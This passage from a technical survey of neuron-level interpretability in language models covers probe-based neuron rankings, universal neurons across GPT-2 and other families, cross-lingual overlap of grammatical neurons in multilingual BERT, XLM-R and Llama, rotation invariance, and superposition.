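Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that fastText needed about 10 dimensions and multilingual BERT about 35, averaged over 36 languages and all the attributes they tested. They took one vector per word from each model, so copies in other layers could not affect the result. With only two dimensions, the normalised mutual information was 0.306 for fastText, about twice BERT's. The difference shrank to 0.053 with 50 dimensions.

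For these fastText vectors, 10 dimensions are 3.3% of the 300 available, while for BERT, 35 dimensions are 4.6% of 768. BERT needs 3.5 times as many dimensions but only 1.4 times as large a share of the vector.

fastText's design probably helps it do better with two dimensions, because it builds a word's vector from short character sequences and so has direct access to endings such as "-ed". Vector width can't easily explain the result, since a search through 768 dimensions has more chances to find a good pair than a search through fastText's 300, yet fastText's best pair carries more information.

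With 50 dimensions, fastText scored higher than BERT for most attributes, the exceptions being animacy, gender and number, even though BERT should have an advantage in using context. For example, "make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make", but fastText gives it the same vector in both. The Gaussian probe may be part of the reason fastText scored higher. If BERT's activations follow a bell curve less closely than fastText's, BERT will seem to encode less.

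The pattern also did not hold in the Indic languages, where BERT concentrated more information in just two dimensions than fastText did. The comparison covers only BERT's final layer, and an earlier layer might concentrate information in fewer dimensions.

### Translation encoders and language models

Dalvi and colleagues based their guess that translation encoders distribute information more widely than language models on the average gap in accuracy between the top and bottom 10% of neurons after retraining. The table shows this gap in percentage points for each task, together with the gap under masking:

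| Task | Retraining: translation | Retraining: language model | Masking: translation | Masking: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French parts of speech | 16.3 | 21.9 | 39.4 | 17.8 |
| English parts of speech | 8.5 | 23.4 | 54.0 | 35.8 |
| English semantic tags | 12.2 | 11.1 | 35.2 | 27.8 |
| German parts of speech | 14.3 | 45.5 | 50.2 | 23.0 |
| Average | 12.8 | 25.5 | 44.7 | 26.1 |

Under masking, the order reverses and the translation encoders look more concentrated. The retraining result also depends heavily on German. Without German, the averages are 12.3 and 18.8 points, and for semantic tags the two kinds of network hardly differ. The best support for the original conclusion comes from finer morphological tags in French and German, where the language models had the larger gap on both tests.

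Dalvi and colleagues mention the difference in reading direction as another possible explanation. Direction matters for grammar because the words after "saw" can show whether it is a verb or a noun, and a left-to-right model has not yet processed those words when it encodes "saw".

Reading direction probably affects the number of neurons too, because reading in both directions doubles the size of each layer. 10% would be about 200 neurons in the translation encoder but about 100 in a language model with otherwise similar settings. A new probe can do more with the bottom 200 neurons than with the bottom 100, which would narrow the gap for translation even if both networks distributed information equally. A fair test would use networks with the same reading direction and number of neurons.

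### Differences that come from the probe

Durrani and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the penalty strengths for each encoder. For parts of speech, the selected L2 strength was a hundred times weaker for ELMo than for BERT. For supertags, the selected L1 strength was ten times higher for Transformer-ELMo than for the other three encoders. Transformer-ELMo also needed far more neurons than the others on supertags, and the penalty may be partly responsible.

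Using the same strengths for every encoder would not solve the problem, because their activations have different scales. A researcher can standardise the activations and then compare the encoders twice, once with separately chosen strengths and once with the same strengths for all. If the order of the encoders changes, the difference between them is not reliable.

The encoders also had different accuracy targets, because each only had to come close to the accuracy of its own full probe. An encoder with a worse full probe therefore had an easier target. For supertags, BERT's full probe scored 92.16%, which set a target of 91.66%. ELMo scored only 91.19% even with all 3,072 neurons, so the 1,014 neurons counted as sufficient for ELMo met a lower target than BERT's.

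The full probes also differed in how much they could memorise. For parts of speech, selectivity with all neurons was 14.45 points for BERT and 23.49 for XLNet, so memorised words may account for more of BERT's target than of XLNet's. Plotting both task accuracy and control-task accuracy against the number of neurons for every encoder gives a fuller comparison than a single neuron count.

### Matching neurons by their activations

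Even if tense takes 30 neurons in each of two encoders, those neurons may respond to different words. To find out whether separately trained networks contain the same neurons, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, extended the cross-model correlation that Bau and colleagues had used on translation networks. They compared hidden units in the feed-forward blocks of five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights:

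1. Run the same 100 million tokens through all five models and record every neuron's activations.
2. For each neuron in one model, find the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four.
3. Repeat the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of them. This shows how high the best correlation would be if individual neurons had no special role.
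4. Average both results over the four models and subtract the second from the first. The difference is the excess correlation.

For example, if a neuron's best matches have correlations of 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.75. If the average for the random mixtures is 0.20, the excess correlation is 0.55.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) exceeded this threshold. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. A neuron's best match tended to lie at a similar depth in the other network.

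Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons for grammatical features (plurals, negation and verb forms) throughout the network, while neurons that respond to one particular word were mostly in the first two layers. Many of these single-word neurons had near-duplicates, which complicates one-to-one matching because a neuron can have several almost equally good partners. But few had nearly identical weights, so the duplicates may respond to the same common words but differ on rarer ones.

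The number of universal neurons depends on the threshold, for which there is no principled choice. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. At the last point, 11.33% of neurons were universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5 and 2.41% with 0.6. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next.

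Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while setting all the non-universal ones to zero had little effect. The second result is surprising because it would mean the models could do without about 94% of these neurons. It needs replication, preferably by setting neurons to their average activations instead of zero and using groups of equal size.

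### Matching across sizes and families

GPT-2 medium had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the share falls as models grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues tested this in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), using models of about 100 million to 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They counted two neurons as matched if each was the other's best match, without requiring a minimum correlation.

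Models from different families split text into different tokens. One may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". Dravid and colleagues therefore divided the text only where both models had a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece.

They also compared pairs of Pythia models of the same size with different random seeds:

| Parameters | Neurons | Matched | Share |
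|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Larger models have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. The number of matches R follows a power law in the number of neurons N:

R = c · N^α

For these pairs, α is 0.68, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the matches by 2^0.68 = 1.6 and reduces the share of neurons that match by a fifth. Across the four families, α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. Chance can't explain the trend. Untrained Pythia models had 51 to 143 matches, and pairing each activation in one model with an activation from a different place in the text left about 20 to 100 matches.

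Dravid and colleagues explain the trend by competition for neurons. In their model, the most useful features get neurons largely to themselves, and these neurons recur in other networks. Less useful features share neurons, in combinations that differ between networks. If a feature's usefulness falls with its rank r as r^(−β), the number of features with their own neuron grows as N^(1/β). An α of 0.68 corresponds to a β of about 1.5.

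The matching criterion greatly affects how many neurons match. The larger Pythia model and GPT-2 medium have the same number of neurons, but the mutual-best rule matched 5,178 in the Pythia model, while 1,253 in GPT-2 medium counted as universal. The models and texts also differ, but the threshold of 0.5 probably accounts for much of the gap.

These studies match hidden units, but most rankings for linguistic properties use the dimensions of layer outputs, which match much less well across models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared models of about a billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. The median correlation between a dimension and its best match in another model was only 0.14, and leaving out the outlier dimensions did not change this.

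The layers still had a lot in common, since a linear map combining all of one model's dimensions explained 61% of the variance in another's. Most of the shared information is therefore in combinations of dimensions, because the individual coordinates of a layer's output are largely arbitrary. A search for Llama's "tense dimension" in Qwen would probably fail, even if both models represent tense in much the same way.

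Sparse autoencoders gave better matches. When Ognev and colleagues trained one for each model, the median best correlation between features was about 0.45. It was only 0.77 for two autoencoders trained on the same Qwen3 model with different seeds, so part of the mismatch between models comes from the autoencoders. A single dictionary of features for all four models reached 0.79, although its training explicitly rewarded agreement between the models.

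### Similar scores with different neurons

Two encoders can reach the same probe accuracy with the same number of neurons but organise the information differently. Suppose each has two tense neurons. In the first, both neurons respond weakly to all past verbs, and a probe averages them to reduce noise. In the second, one neuron responds to regular past verbs such as "walked" and the other to irregular ones such as "saw". Both encoders might need two neurons for 95% accuracy, but losing one neuron would make the signal noisier for all past verbs in the first encoder, while in the second it would remove the signal for either regular or irregular verbs.

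Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a difference in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of them an additional goal that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Both versions classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly. Their scores were also almost the same on RSA and CKA, two standard measures of whether networks treat the same inputs as similar. RSA was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both.

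To compare the neurons themselves, Bertram and colleagues treated each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to all the inputs. They compared the shapes of these clouds of points, which does not require matching individual neurons. Similarity on this measure fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also did worse on blurred digits, averaging 28.2% accuracy against 31.8%, so the difference in organisation also affected behaviour.

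Similarity scores can also reflect a small group of neurons and miss what the rest do. In recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, a well-chosen 5% of neurons was often enough for near-maximum similarity to the full population. RSA and CKA scores stayed high even for randomly chosen neurons. A nearest-neighbour classifier was more sensitive, and its score on one dataset fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the chosen neurons came from a few clusters. Probes are also classifiers, so they may detect some differences that RSA and CKA miss.

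Bertram and colleagues studied vision, and their results may not carry over fully to grammar in language models. They don't claim that their measure identifies the neurons that cause a network's behaviour. But the digit experiment still shows that equal scores are poor evidence that two networks are organised the same way.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Use the same sentences, labels, data splits and way of combining word pieces for every encoder. If neurons are to be matched across different tokenizers, compare activations only over identical stretches of text.
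- Count the same kind of neuron in every encoder. Report the number of sufficient neurons, the total number and the width of a layer, so that readers can calculate any share they need.
- Standardise the activations before training a linear probe, and check whether the result depends on a few outlier dimensions.
- Rank the neurons of each layer separately as well as all layers together. A difference that appears only in the joint ranking may come from near-copies.
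- Report the penalty strengths, and repeat the comparison with the same strengths for all encoders.
- Compare full curves of accuracy against the number of neurons. If a single number is necessary, use an accuracy that every encoder can reach, and show how the number changes with a looser target.
- Compare the top neurons with random sets of the same size and with a ranking for shuffled labels, separately for each encoder. McCallum and Grierson use shuffled labels in this way to count how many neurons track a feature more closely than chance would allow.
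- Include several copies of the same encoder trained with different seeds, where they exist. Two designs differ reliably only if the difference between them is larger than the difference between seeds.
- Repeat the comparison with a second ranking method, such as mean differences, that does not depend on a probe.
- Before claiming that two encoders represent a property in the same way, compare how their neurons respond to individual words, and test whether altering the top neurons has the same effect on both outputs.

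## Comparing top neurons across languages and linguistic properties

Neuron 412 in layer 7 of multilingual BERT is the same neuron whether the input is Spanish or French and whether the probe predicts number or tense, so researchers can directly intersect sets of top neurons from the same encoder. Related labels and related languages usually share more top neurons than expected by chance, but most of the top neurons for a property still differ between languages. Researchers have also found less sharing when they altered neurons than when they only probed them.

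### Open and closed word classes

Closed classes, such as determiners or the months of the year, have a small, fixed set of words, while open classes, such as nouns, keep gaining new ones. Dalvi and colleagues found that months needed fewer neurons than nouns in translation encoders, and this difference extends to other classes. Full stops, English wh-adverbs ("where", "when") and German postpositions needed fewer than ten neurons each, while verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, like nouns. Locations were also spread across many neurons. Durrani and colleagues found a similar pattern in pre-trained language models, where interjections needed fewer neurons than nouns and adjectives.

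Sajjad and colleagues attribute the difference to the nature of the concept, but the number of words in each class may be enough to explain it. There are twelve months and thousands of nouns. A probe can recognise months from a few neurons that respond to particular words, even if no neuron represents months as a group. Interjections also suggest that vocabulary matters, because Universal Dependencies treats them as an open class, but they are rare in newspaper text, so a probe is trained on few of them. In a penalised probe, the weights for a rare label also tend to stay small, since increasing them improves predictions for only a few words.

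Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion for Llama-3-8B in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, using the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. For each part of speech, they ranked the features by their weights in an L1 probe and counted how many it took for 95% of the words to activate at least one. Closed classes again needed fewer. Bondielli and colleagues interpret this mainly as a difference in lexical variety, because a few features that each respond to one word form can cover a class with only a few forms.

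Memorising words can't explain all of the probe's accuracy. It scored 88% on the real tags and 54% when every word type had a random tag, a selectivity of 34 points. But this figure covers all parts of speech together, so it doesn't show whether the few features for determiners represent determiners as a class or just "the" and "a".

A better control would give both kinds of class the same vocabulary size. A researcher could pick twelve nouns about as common as the months, count the neurons a probe needs to tell them from all other words, and repeat this with twelve random words. If the probe needs as few neurons for the random words as for the months, the low count for months reflects vocabulary size. If it needs many more for the random words, the encoder probably represents months as a group. Training the probe on nine months and testing it on the other three would check this directly.

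### Neurons that several labels share

Dalvi and colleagues found neurons common to all forms of adjectives, along with others specific to comparatives ("larger") or superlatives ("largest"). When they compared coarse and fine sets of French tags, several neurons for the third-person singular and plural future tense matched a single neuron for the coarse future-tense tag. They conclude that the network recognises a hierarchy of linguistic properties.

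The future-tense result is weak evidence for this. Every verb with one of the fine tags also has the coarse one, so a neuron that predicts one tag well will tend to predict the other. The adjectives are better evidence, since each adjective has only one of the three tags. The overlap in neurons between labels also depends on the encoder, and each neuron in XLNet is used for fewer labels than in BERT.

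Different kinds of grammatical agreement share neurons too. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons for each of the 67 phenomena in BLiMP. Two random sets of that size would share 1% of their neurons. Pairs of phenomena that both involve determiner–noun agreement ("these cats") shared 69% on average, pairs involving subject–verb agreement shared 40%, and pairs involving agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to shared 23%. Phenomena from two different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23%, while an agreement phenomenon and an unrelated phenomenon shared 6% to 8%. No neuron was in the top set for all 67 phenomena, but one in Gemma-3-4B was in 52 of them.

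Some of this overlap may come from a general response to unexpected words. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The neurons that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement neurons by 13%, slightly less than the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement.

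Two labels can also share neurons because the same words express both. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse-autoencoder features for pairs of labels such as "masculine" and "singular". The average overlap was 13.9%, but masculine and singular shared 40.6%. The French pronoun "il" is both, and many adjectives mark gender and number with a single ending.

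### The 43-language study

The largest comparison of neurons across languages is *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, in which Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues studied 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. They used multilingual BERT and the base and large versions of XLM-R. For each language and category, they trained a latent-variable probe on the final layer and greedily selected 50 neurons. They then counted the neurons each pair of languages shared and checked each overlap with a permutation test and the Holm–Bonferroni correction.

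On average, two languages shared about 20% of their top 50 neurons, or ten neurons. The chance level is 6.5% in the two models with 768 neurons per layer and 4.9% in XLM-R-large, which has 1,024. The table shows the share of language pairs with a significant overlap for some of the categories:

| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
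| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

A pair that misses significance may still share far more neurons than chance predicts. Two random sets of 50 neurons from 768 have only about a 0.0008 probability of sharing ten or more. But the correction for testing 666 pairs is so strict that a pair sharing ten neurons, the average for grammatical number, would usually miss significance.

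The correction also makes it hard to compare categories. The pair with the largest overlap needs 12 shared neurons to count as significant for number, but only nine for the comparison category (as in "large" and "larger"), which has ten pairs. This lower threshold is one reason 90% of the comparison pairs were significant in XLM-R-base.

Overlap tends to be lower for categories with more labels, though number and person are exceptions. Case is an extreme example because languages differ in which cases they have. Finnish has many more cases than German, so some neurons distinguish Finnish cases that German lacks.

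Languages of the same genus, a close group such as the Baltic languages, shared more neurons than unrelated languages. Languages with similar syntax also shared more neurons for most categories. This relation was strongest for animacy, but almost all the languages in this sample that mark it are Slavic, so this may be weak evidence about syntax in general. However, according to *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025), earlier researchers observed that similar languages may not share many neurons in the language model BLOOM.

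Languages with more training text also shared more neurons. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues attribute this to the model's better representations of those languages. Noise could also contribute, because if a model represents a language poorly, the neuron ranking for that language will vary more from sample to sample and overlap less with the rankings for other languages. Comparing rankings from two halves of one language's data would show the most overlap to expect.

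The effect of model size is less clear. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues conclude that languages share fewer neurons in XLM-R-large than in XLM-R-base, and suggest that a small model has to reuse neurons across languages because it lacks room for separate ones. From the base to the large version, the share of significant pairs falls in 11 of the 14 categories. But it rises sharply for number and part of speech, which make up almost half of all pairs, and the overall share rises from about 30% to 42%. Some of this rise may be because XLM-R-large is wider, which makes the same overlap less likely to occur by chance.

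### Number in Spanish and French

Antverg and Belinkov found much more overlap when they ranked neurons by mean difference. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. The linear weight ranking was less consistent across languages, and the Gaussian ranking rarely showed such consistency.

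Duplicate neurons may explain much of this difference. Suppose ten nearly identical neurons encode grammatical number in both languages. Mean-difference ranking puts all ten in both top sets. A greedy search selects one for each language and skips the rest. If the choice depends on small differences in the data, the search selects the same neuron for both languages only one time in ten. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues also selected neurons greedily, so their 20% figure probably understates how much the languages share.

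Mean-difference ranking could have the opposite problem, because outlier dimensions may inflate the overlap. In XLM-R, the top sets overlapped at least as much as chance predicts for all pairs of settings, including different properties in different languages. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some XLM-R neurons encode several properties, but differences in scale between neurons could also produce this overlap. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two different properties in different languages, such as number in Spanish and tense in French. Only overlap above this baseline is evidence of shared number neurons.

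### A causal test of agreement neurons

The overlaps so far concern encoded information. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, instead ranked neurons by their effect on the choice of verb. They gave a model a sentence such as "The doctor near the cars ___ it" and compared the probabilities of the wrong and right verb forms:

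y = p(observe) / p(observes)

They then ran the sentence with "doctors" instead of "doctor", recorded the activation of one neuron, and copied it into the run with "doctor". The neuron's natural indirect effect (NIE) is the average relative change in y:

NIE = average of (y after the change / y before the change) − 1

If y rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the effect is 0.5. A positive effect means the neuron favours the verb form that agrees with the subject. Copying an activation also avoids the unnatural values that zeroing can create.

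Mueller and colleagues tested multilingual BERT and XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word, on English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish sentences. They compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each language and sentence structure. Within English, different structures shared many neurons. These neurons seem fairly specific to agreement, because they were not the ones that responded to common word pairs or to plausible combinations such as "red apple".

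Across languages, the overlap was much lower. In XGLM, the overlap was above chance for every pair of structures, but most agreement neurons were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, which learns by predicting masked words, languages rarely shared agreement neurons, and most overlaps were not significant. Mueller and colleagues deliberately chose mostly closely related languages, where sharing is most likely. Even so, the effects were concentrated in similar layers across languages, so layer profiles can be similar even when the neurons differ.

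### How both findings can hold

The two results are closer than they appear, because languages that share 20% of their top neurons still differ in the other 80%. The studies also used sets of very different sizes. Fifty neurons are 6.5% of one layer in multilingual BERT, while 30 neurons are 0.3% of all its layers together. A neuron that is moderately important in both languages can be in the larger sets but not in the smaller ones.

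Number probes and agreement tests also target different neurons. The same neuron could mark both English "cats" and French "chats" as plural, which would help a probe in either language. To produce the verb, the model has to turn this information into English "observe" or French "observent", and the neurons that do so may well be specific to each language.

Changing one neuron at a time also underestimates the importance of shared neurons that have duplicates. One could test this by simultaneously changing all the neurons that two languages share in a probing study and measuring the effect on verbs in both languages.

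### Shared grammar in large language models

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared agreement neurons across languages in Gemma-3-4B. Russian and English agreement phenomena shared 10% of their top neurons on average, and Chinese and English shared 2%, compared with 1% expected by chance. However, the Chinese phenomena are not equivalent to the English ones, because Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects. The Chinese tests mostly concern pronouns and the classifiers that link numerals to nouns.

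A comparison of subject–verb agreement alone is fairer. Across 90 languages, the overlap in top neurons ranged from zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton to 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among the 57 languages with complete syntactic data, more similar languages shared more neurons. But closely related languages share many word forms, which could produce some of the overlap. Kryvosheieva and colleagues deleted neurons only in English tests, so it is unknown whether the shared neurons matter in both languages of a pair.

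The strongest evidence for shared grammar comes from Brinkmann and colleagues, who studied sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each of up to 23 languages and selected the 32 features with the largest estimated effect on the probe's output. Languages shared up to half of these features, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%.

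That test shows what the probes rely on, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature often switched the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other properties. But they often had to push features far beyond their normal values and tune the change for each concept and language, and some attempts produced nonsense.

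Because each feature can involve many neurons, languages could share a "plural" feature even if their top 50 neurons differ. If hundreds of neurons each contribute slightly to the feature, small differences between languages can determine which neurons rank highest.

### Language-specific neurons

The best evidence for language-specific neurons concerns whole languages rather than grammatical properties. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the full distribution of each neuron's activations across seven languages and selects neurons whose activations differ for one language or a small group. It tests these neurons by replacing their activations with their average in the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the English neurons raised the loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47, which cuts the typical probability of the correct next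 token to about 23% of its previous value. The harm was mainly to the target language. Changing the English neurons chosen by LAPE, which considers only how often a neuron's activation is positive, had no measurable effect.

Chinese was an exception. Changing its single-language neurons had almost no effect, but changing 232 neurons that it shares with Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. The two languages have very different grammar but share many written characters, so these neurons may respond to the script.

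In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) selected neurons in LLaMA2-7B by their estimated contribution to the output. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. It also lowered English accuracy from 46% to 35%, so the neurons were far from exclusive to Vietnamese. The method failed for Chinese. Zeroing the neurons selected for Chinese lowered accuracy by 1.6 points in Chinese but 3.8 in Vietnamese, and zeroing an equal number of random neurons lowered Chinese accuracy more. This would make sense if the model processes Chinese mostly with neurons it also uses for other languages.

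Small sets of neurons can be essential for generating text in a language. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues disabled about 0.13% of the neurons in the language model Vicuna, choosing those that consistently mattered for a given language. Its average score for summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.4, while disabling random neurons had no effect. But strengthening such neurons does not seem to improve a model's understanding. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), changing their activations raised accuracy on inference and question-answering tasks in low-resource languages by less than one point.

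## What one neuron can and cannot tell us about linguistic function

Calling a neuron a "tense neuron" takes more evidence than a first-place ranking for tense. The neuron would have to be a natural unit of the network, not just one of many possible axes. It would have to track tense by itself, in every kind of text, and track nothing else. It would also have to affect the output, which only an intervention can test.

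### Rotating the axes

Each neuron is one axis of the activation space, and a linear probe can work equally well with other axes. Suppose neuron 1 is 1 for past verbs and −1 for present ones, while neuron 2 has nothing to do with tense. Rotating the space by 45 degrees replaces them with two new neurons, A and B:

A = (neuron 1 − neuron 2) / √2

B = (neuron 1 + neuron 2) / √2

| Verb | Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | A | B |
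|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked | past | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| saw | past | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| runs | present | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| eats | present | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Before the rotation, weights of 1 and 0 give every past verb a total of 1 and every present verb a total of −1. After it, weights of 0.71 and 0.71 give the same totals. For example, the total for "walked" is 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The probe's accuracy has not changed, but the ranking has gone from one clear tense neuron to a tie. Neither A nor B alone can now classify more than three of the four verbs. Ranking by mean difference changes in the same way, from scores of 2 and 0 to 1.41 for both.

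Ng (2004) proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that this holds for any rotation if the probe is a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. When a rotation M turns each activation vector x into Mx, the best weights θ become Mθ. The totals stay the same because (Mθ) · (Mx) = θ · x. The sum of squared weights also stays the same, and in the example it is 1 before and after the rotation. Gaussian classifiers with full covariance matrices are also rotation-invariant.

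An L1 penalty does depend on the axes. In the example, the sum of absolute weights rises from 1 to 1.41, so an L1 or elastic-net penalty is smaller when the signal lies along one axis. But the penalty can't undo the rotation, and the probe must still use both A and B. Standardising the activations also breaks the exact invariance, but it doesn't make the axes more meaningful.

Comparing L1 and L2 probes could test whether only a few neurons encode tense. One of Ng's simulations had 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which was relevant. As the number of irrelevant inputs grew, the L2 classifier's error approached 50%, while the L1 classifier's error stayed low. If a few neurons encode tense, an L1 probe should likewise need far fewer training words than an L2 probe. If both need about as many, the neurons may be no better than any other set of axes.

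### Why hidden units have better axes

In a transformer, a layer's output passes through weight matrices before later layers use it. Leaving aside the normalisation steps, the network would compute the same function if the outputs of all layers were rotated and the weight matrices adjusted to match. Training therefore does little to favour placing tense on a single dimension. In practice the axes are not completely interchangeable, since outliers occur in fixed dimensions, but that doesn't make the other dimensions meaningful.

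The hidden units of a feed-forward block are different because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Rotating the hidden units therefore changes what the network computes. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. This makes training more likely to align features with single units, but doesn't guarantee it.

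Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 21 compound words such as "social security". The best 50 hidden units in a layer predicted the compounds better than the best 50 axes after a random transformation of the same activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found no sign of a similar advantage for neurons in the output of BERT's final layer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they showed annotators the ten sentences with the highest activations for a neuron or for a random direction. Both annotators saw a common pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions. With only 25 neurons and 33 directions, the comparison could miss a modest difference.

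In recent models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the feed-forward blocks compute each hidden unit as a product, a = σ(g) · u, where g and u are different projections of the input, so the unit can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that the two signs respond to nearly unrelated directions in the input, and treat each unit as two. A linear probe has only one weight per unit, so if a unit's positive values mark past tense and its negative values mark something else, that weight is a compromise between the two. Splitting each unit into a positive and a negative part before training the probe avoids this.

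### One neuron, several functions

Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise. A monosemantic neuron is active for exactly one feature, and a polysemantic neuron for several unrelated ones. The boundary is partly subjective. Knives, forks and spoons share a theme, unlike dice and poetry, but it is less clear whether a neuron that responds to passive verbs and past participles has one function or two.

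One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this in small networks trained on artificial data, including one with five features and two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When features are rarely active, the network can represent more of them in the same two dimensions.

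A simpler example has three features in two dimensions. Suppose the features plural, past and feminine have directions 120 degrees apart:

- plural: (1, 0)
- past: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feminine: (−0.5, −0.87)

A word's activations are the sum of the directions of its active features. To read a feature back, we multiply the activations by its direction, add up the products, and replace any negative result with zero. With French words, this gives:

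| Word | Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Plural | Past | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chats (cats) | plural | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| marcha (walked) | past | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| table (table) | feminine | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| allés (gone) | plural, past | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| allées (gone) | all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for words with one feature. For "allés", both features are recovered at half strength, and for "allées", the three directions cancel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for superposition: few features are active at the same time, and the network can tolerate some interference. Number, tense and gender are common and often occur together, so they are less natural candidates for superposition than rare features such as particular phrases.

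Across the three words with a single feature, neuron 2 has the largest mean difference for both past and feminine. A researcher who ranked neurons only for tense or only for gender would name neuron 2 after whichever property they tested. Ranking the same neurons for many properties is an easy check, but it can only reveal functions for which someone has labels.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. In the rotation example, neurons A and B each mix two features, although two dimensions are enough for both features. To demonstrate superposition, a researcher has to find more features than neurons.

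### A meaning that changes with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four corpora and computed one vector per sentence from the final layer of BERT. In questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each corpus alone would have suggested a clear but different function for the neuron. Across the four corpora, the neurons they examined had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

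They give three reasons. First, the corpora occupy different regions of the activation space, separated well enough that a linear classifier can tell most of them apart. Second, neighbouring vectors within a region belong to similar sentences, and the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. Third, annotators see patterns that aren't there. Both annotators reported a pattern in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

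Some relations between a neuron's activation and a word's frequency hold across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the relations found in one corpus did not carry over to the rest.

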